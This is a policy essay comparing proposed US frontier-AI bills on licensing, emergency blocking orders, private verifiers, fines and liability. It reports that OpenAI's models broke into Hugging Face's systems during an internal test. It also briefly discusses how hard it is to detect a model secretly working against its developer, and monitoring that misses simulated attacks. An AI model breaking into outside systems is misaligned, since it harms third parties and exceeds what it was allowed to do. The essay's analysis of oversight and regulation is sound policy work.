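The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other bills would grant powers this broad.

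The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, does include a general test that requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This test could permit serious risks. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. It would pass because its expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, a tenth of the lives it saved. Many people would still refuse that risk, but they could not do so under this test.

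The bills also differ in how soon they would take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. For comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months. The FRONTIER Act's July text gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish their frameworks. It sets no waiting period for emergency orders.

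The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test, shows a gap in each bill. The MONITOR Act requires approval only before release, and that requirement would not have covered a model that OpenAI had not released. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act's July text can cover internal use, but only if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as California, and nothing made public about the break-in comes close to them.

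The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment as well as before release. But the models broke out during a test, so a developer might argue that it had not yet deployed them. The bill's liability rules fit this case better because they would hold developers responsible for unintended actions against third parties.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in that prompted it, but the bill would probably not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

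Congress also has to decide whether a federal law replaces state laws. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. Trahan's revision would let states keep stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors likewise call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

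Technology companies want a single set of rules because complying with many costs more, which is a fair complaint about 50 different reporting forms. But a weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Bullock thought the June draft from which FRONTIER grew was the best federal framework proposed until then, but that its sweeping override of state law would make it do more harm than good. Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

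None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself.

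### Private verifiers or government testers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check developers. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, such a body would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which is more than the Illinois auditor has to do. The requirement would apply only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

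After the verifier reports, the company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough, and both its findings and this opinion go to the regulator. The company must also publish a redacted copy of the report. If federal or state lawyers think the company has removed too much, they can ask the regulator to compare the redactions with the original. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

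A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. This gives it a reason to look hard for problems, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the important ones harder to find. Victims could rarely sue a verifier, because the bill makes it immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill therefore relies almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence to keep verifiers careful.

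Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government cannot simply run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet", as the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* puts it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite a law.

That argument would be stronger if there were more companies to verify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent with so few. A verifier with five customers may lose a fifth of its market if it displeases one. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

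Who tests a model should depend on the danger being tested for. Officials with access to classified information should test whether it could help someone with weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Private teams could check a company's internal monitoring and whether it follows its own rules, as long as the company does not choose them or pay them directly. Government testers also need checking, and a second team with no stake in the administration's policy could repeat part of their work.

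### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for legislation on 30 November. Besides the risk assessments and waiting period described earlier, it would put evaluators inside companies, let the government block models that fail independent tests, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before developing more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

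This is a stronger position than the company took in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The outline is an essay, so legislators should judge Anthropic by the bill text it supports.

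Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would still require someone to decide which models are too powerful, so it would need many of the same tests and officials as a licensing system.

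### The argument for licensing

Licensing is the most demanding of the powers now under discussion, short of a ban. The case for it depends on five claims:

1. Some frontier models could do harm that nobody can repair or pay for afterwards.
2. Tests can identify many of these models before release.
3. Developers will not reliably hold them back.
4. Officials would make better decisions than developers, on the whole.
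5. The harm they prevented would justify the delay and the mistakes.

A few models could plausibly cause irreparable harm. A company cannot revive the victims of a biological attack or recall published weights. This supports requiring licences only for models above a high capability threshold. Licensing every new chatbot would occupy scarce testers with products whose harms ordinary law can handle, such as bad tax advice that a company can refund.

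Tests can identify some dangers reliably enough for a regulator to base a decision on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, established that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network. Tests are much less reliable for judging whether a model would secretly work against its developer. AP quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, warning that more powerful models are harder to oversee. A licence would therefore be more useful against misuse than against loss of control.

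Sceptics reply that regulators lack the skill to judge even the easier cases. This objection is serious because unskilled officials may approve whatever a company sends them, or refuse everything to protect themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a release requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose CAISI could review 10 models a year and developers submitted 12. After three years, six models would be waiting, and the last would wait more than seven months.

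Legislators can fix this if they are willing to pay. A levy on developers could fund enough testers at competitive salaries. The licensing duty could first cover cyberattacks, where the tests are best, and later extend to other dangers. The regulator would need to know enough to notice a weak test or a missing assumption, but it would not need to understand a model better than its developers do. Congress should not create the licence unless it will fund that level of expertise.

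Evidence about whether developers hold back dangerous models is mixed. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, and Anthropic paused general releases in November. But both companies could reverse those decisions at any time, and their competitors did not have to join them. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing powerful models.

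OpenAI's past support for licensing makes some people suspect that licensing protects established companies. Paperwork that costs $5 million could ruin a new company but is trivial for one with billions in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's July text avoids much of this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. But a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would escape those duties, and officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and pay for the review from a common levy, so that a small company would have to submit a dangerous model but would not go bankrupt doing so.

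Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal to license companies instead of models is the one most likely to favour incumbents. She wants AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Some of her ideas are sensible, such as quarterly safety certificates that executives sign under penalty of perjury. But a start-up would need votes in Congress to grow beyond $1 billion, and its larger rivals already employ lobbyists to influence those votes.

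The risk of political abuse is the main reason to doubt that officials would decide better than companies. An administration could delay a critic's model, approve a donor's, or make approval depend on how a chatbot answers questions about the president. These risks are a good reason to fear a licence with vague criteria, but not to prefer the present system, in which the government has already asked one company to limit a release and has cut off another's foreign customers, both times without publishing any criteria. A law can at least require officials to give reasons for a judge to review.

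Delay has real drawbacks. A hospital may get a better diagnostic tool a month later, and software maintainers may have to wait for a model that could find the flaws in their code. A developer can shorten the delay by submitting a model for review while still preparing the product. The law should also exempt repairs, so that a company does not have to wait a month for permission to close a security hole. For a model that would otherwise go on sale to millions of people, 30 days is a reasonable wait to check whether it can help a novice cause mass harm.

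Whether a review would let foreign competitors overtake American ones depends on how long it lasts and what it stops. In cybersecurity, open-weight models recently trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead in public products, but it need not slow research if the company can keep working with the model internally. A seven-month queue would use up the whole lead, and a rule that also delayed internal use could slow research. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors would set American companies back more than a 30-day review, but it also addresses a greater danger.

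American licensing cannot stop someone abroad from publishing a dangerous model. If a comparable model is already freely available, the regulator should take that into account and usually approve the release. Approval should not be automatic, because the American model could still cause harm and might be better and easier to use.

Together these points support a narrow licence for models that cross a published threshold for serious harm. Licensing should start with dangers that testers can measure, and the regulator should have a large enough budget to decide within a month. Developers of models below the threshold should have to report what they tested and face penalties if they mislead anyone.

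### Limits on a power to block

Even without licensing, a government needs a way to stop a model in an emergency. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed limits on such a power. These limits compare well with the June directive, which Anthropic received one evening without specific details of the danger.

**Criteria and reasons.** The Commerce Secretary would have to describe the conduct that creates the imminent catastrophic risk, what the order forbids, and what would end it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. The bill also requires that final orders be published, with redactions where necessary, and that Congress be notified within three days of any order.

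**Time limits.** The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

**Review.** A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The government would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

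The weak point is that, until the final order, a developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim. A mistaken order might therefore stand for more than six weeks, reviewed only by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, an order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it about $8.3 billion. An order against one model would cost less, but still enough to give an unscrupulous official considerable power over the company. A judge should be able to hear an urgent challenge within a few days, in private if the evidence is secret.

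The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who runs the technical office, but could overrule that official. Publishing the technical advice with the order would make it harder to present a political decision as a safety decision.

The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This would help prevent a repeat of June, but officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as ordinary national security. It would help even less with a polite request like the one to OpenAI, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House is unlikely to sue over a favour it has agreed to do. The law should require officials to publish such requests,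 at least after a short delay.

There is also room for a power between licensing and emergency orders. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. If a verifier finds that monitoring misses 40% of simulated attacks, for example, the fault may be serious long before anyone can prove that disaster is close. The June draft let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner. Requiring a judge's agreement would be slower than an emergency order but much harder for an administration to abuse. Congress could adopt this process for faults that can safely wait a week or two.

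### Fines and liability

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more than it gains. Under California's SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes:

$17 billion ÷ 132,480 ≈ $128,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $128,000 ≈ 8 minutes

The maximum fine for one violation therefore equals about eight minutes of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its verification rules (about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue) and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order (about 5%). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $20 million a day. A company might pay any of these fines if the model was profitable enough. Its executives may worry more about the July text's prison term of up to ten years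 for wilfully violating an emergency order.

A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, the EU's maximum, equals about 11 days of revenue for any company. If Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in each of four quarters, its annual turnover would be $68 billion and the 3% maximum would be about $2 billion.

The EU's formula sets fines too low when a company is growing very fast, because it uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four such quarters would total $5.6 billion, and a 3% fine would be $168 million, less than one day of revenue at the 2026 rate. A legislature could fix this by using turnover from the most recent four quarters.

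The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose a developer skips a required test, releases its model two weeks early, and earns an extra $20 million a day. It gains $280 million. If the regulator catches one such breach in four, the expected cost of a fine is:

- $1 million maximum: 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000
- $2 billion maximum: 0.25 × $2 billion = $500 million

Only the larger fine makes the breach unprofitable. But if the regulator catches one breach in ten, even a $2 billion fine has an expected cost of only $200 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable again. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which companies also care about, but that too happens only if the breach is discovered.

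Liability can make developers pay for harm even if they broke no specific safety rule. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim such as Hugging Face would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The SAFE AI Act would instead hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on its final wording, the victim might need to prove only what the model did and how much damage it caused.

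This would give developers a reason to prevent failures that no regulator had thought of. It might punish a careful company for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, but someone has to bear the cost, and the company that profits from the model is better placed to insure against it than a stranger whose systems the model attacks.

Liability works poorly for the worst disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the danger. Liability therefore cannot replace testing before release, but it can support the other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption,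 as what would give a developer's other duties consequences, though turning that principle into a workable legal standard is difficult.

### When nobody checks compliance

New York City already requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an independent auditor must test the tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

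The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. That was a poor choice, because people who never get an interview seldom know that software rejected them. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York state comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

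The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Some may have had an innocent explanation, but if all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of them. At that detection rate, a $2 billion fine for a frontier developer would have an expected cost of about $120 million, less than half of what the company in the example gained by skipping a test.

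The law also left employers to decide whether their tools were covered. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer could conclude that its recruiters still made the real decisions and publish nothing. An outsider who found no audit on a company's website could not tell whether the company was breaking the law or did not think the law applied. Frontier developers have similar freedom in deciding whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

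Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because a federal regulator would have perhaps five large developers to watch, while New York has thousands of employers. The regulator could inspect every developer each year without waiting for a complaint. It could ask each developer for a list of all the models and incidents it had decided were outside the law, and check a sample of those decisions against the developer's records.
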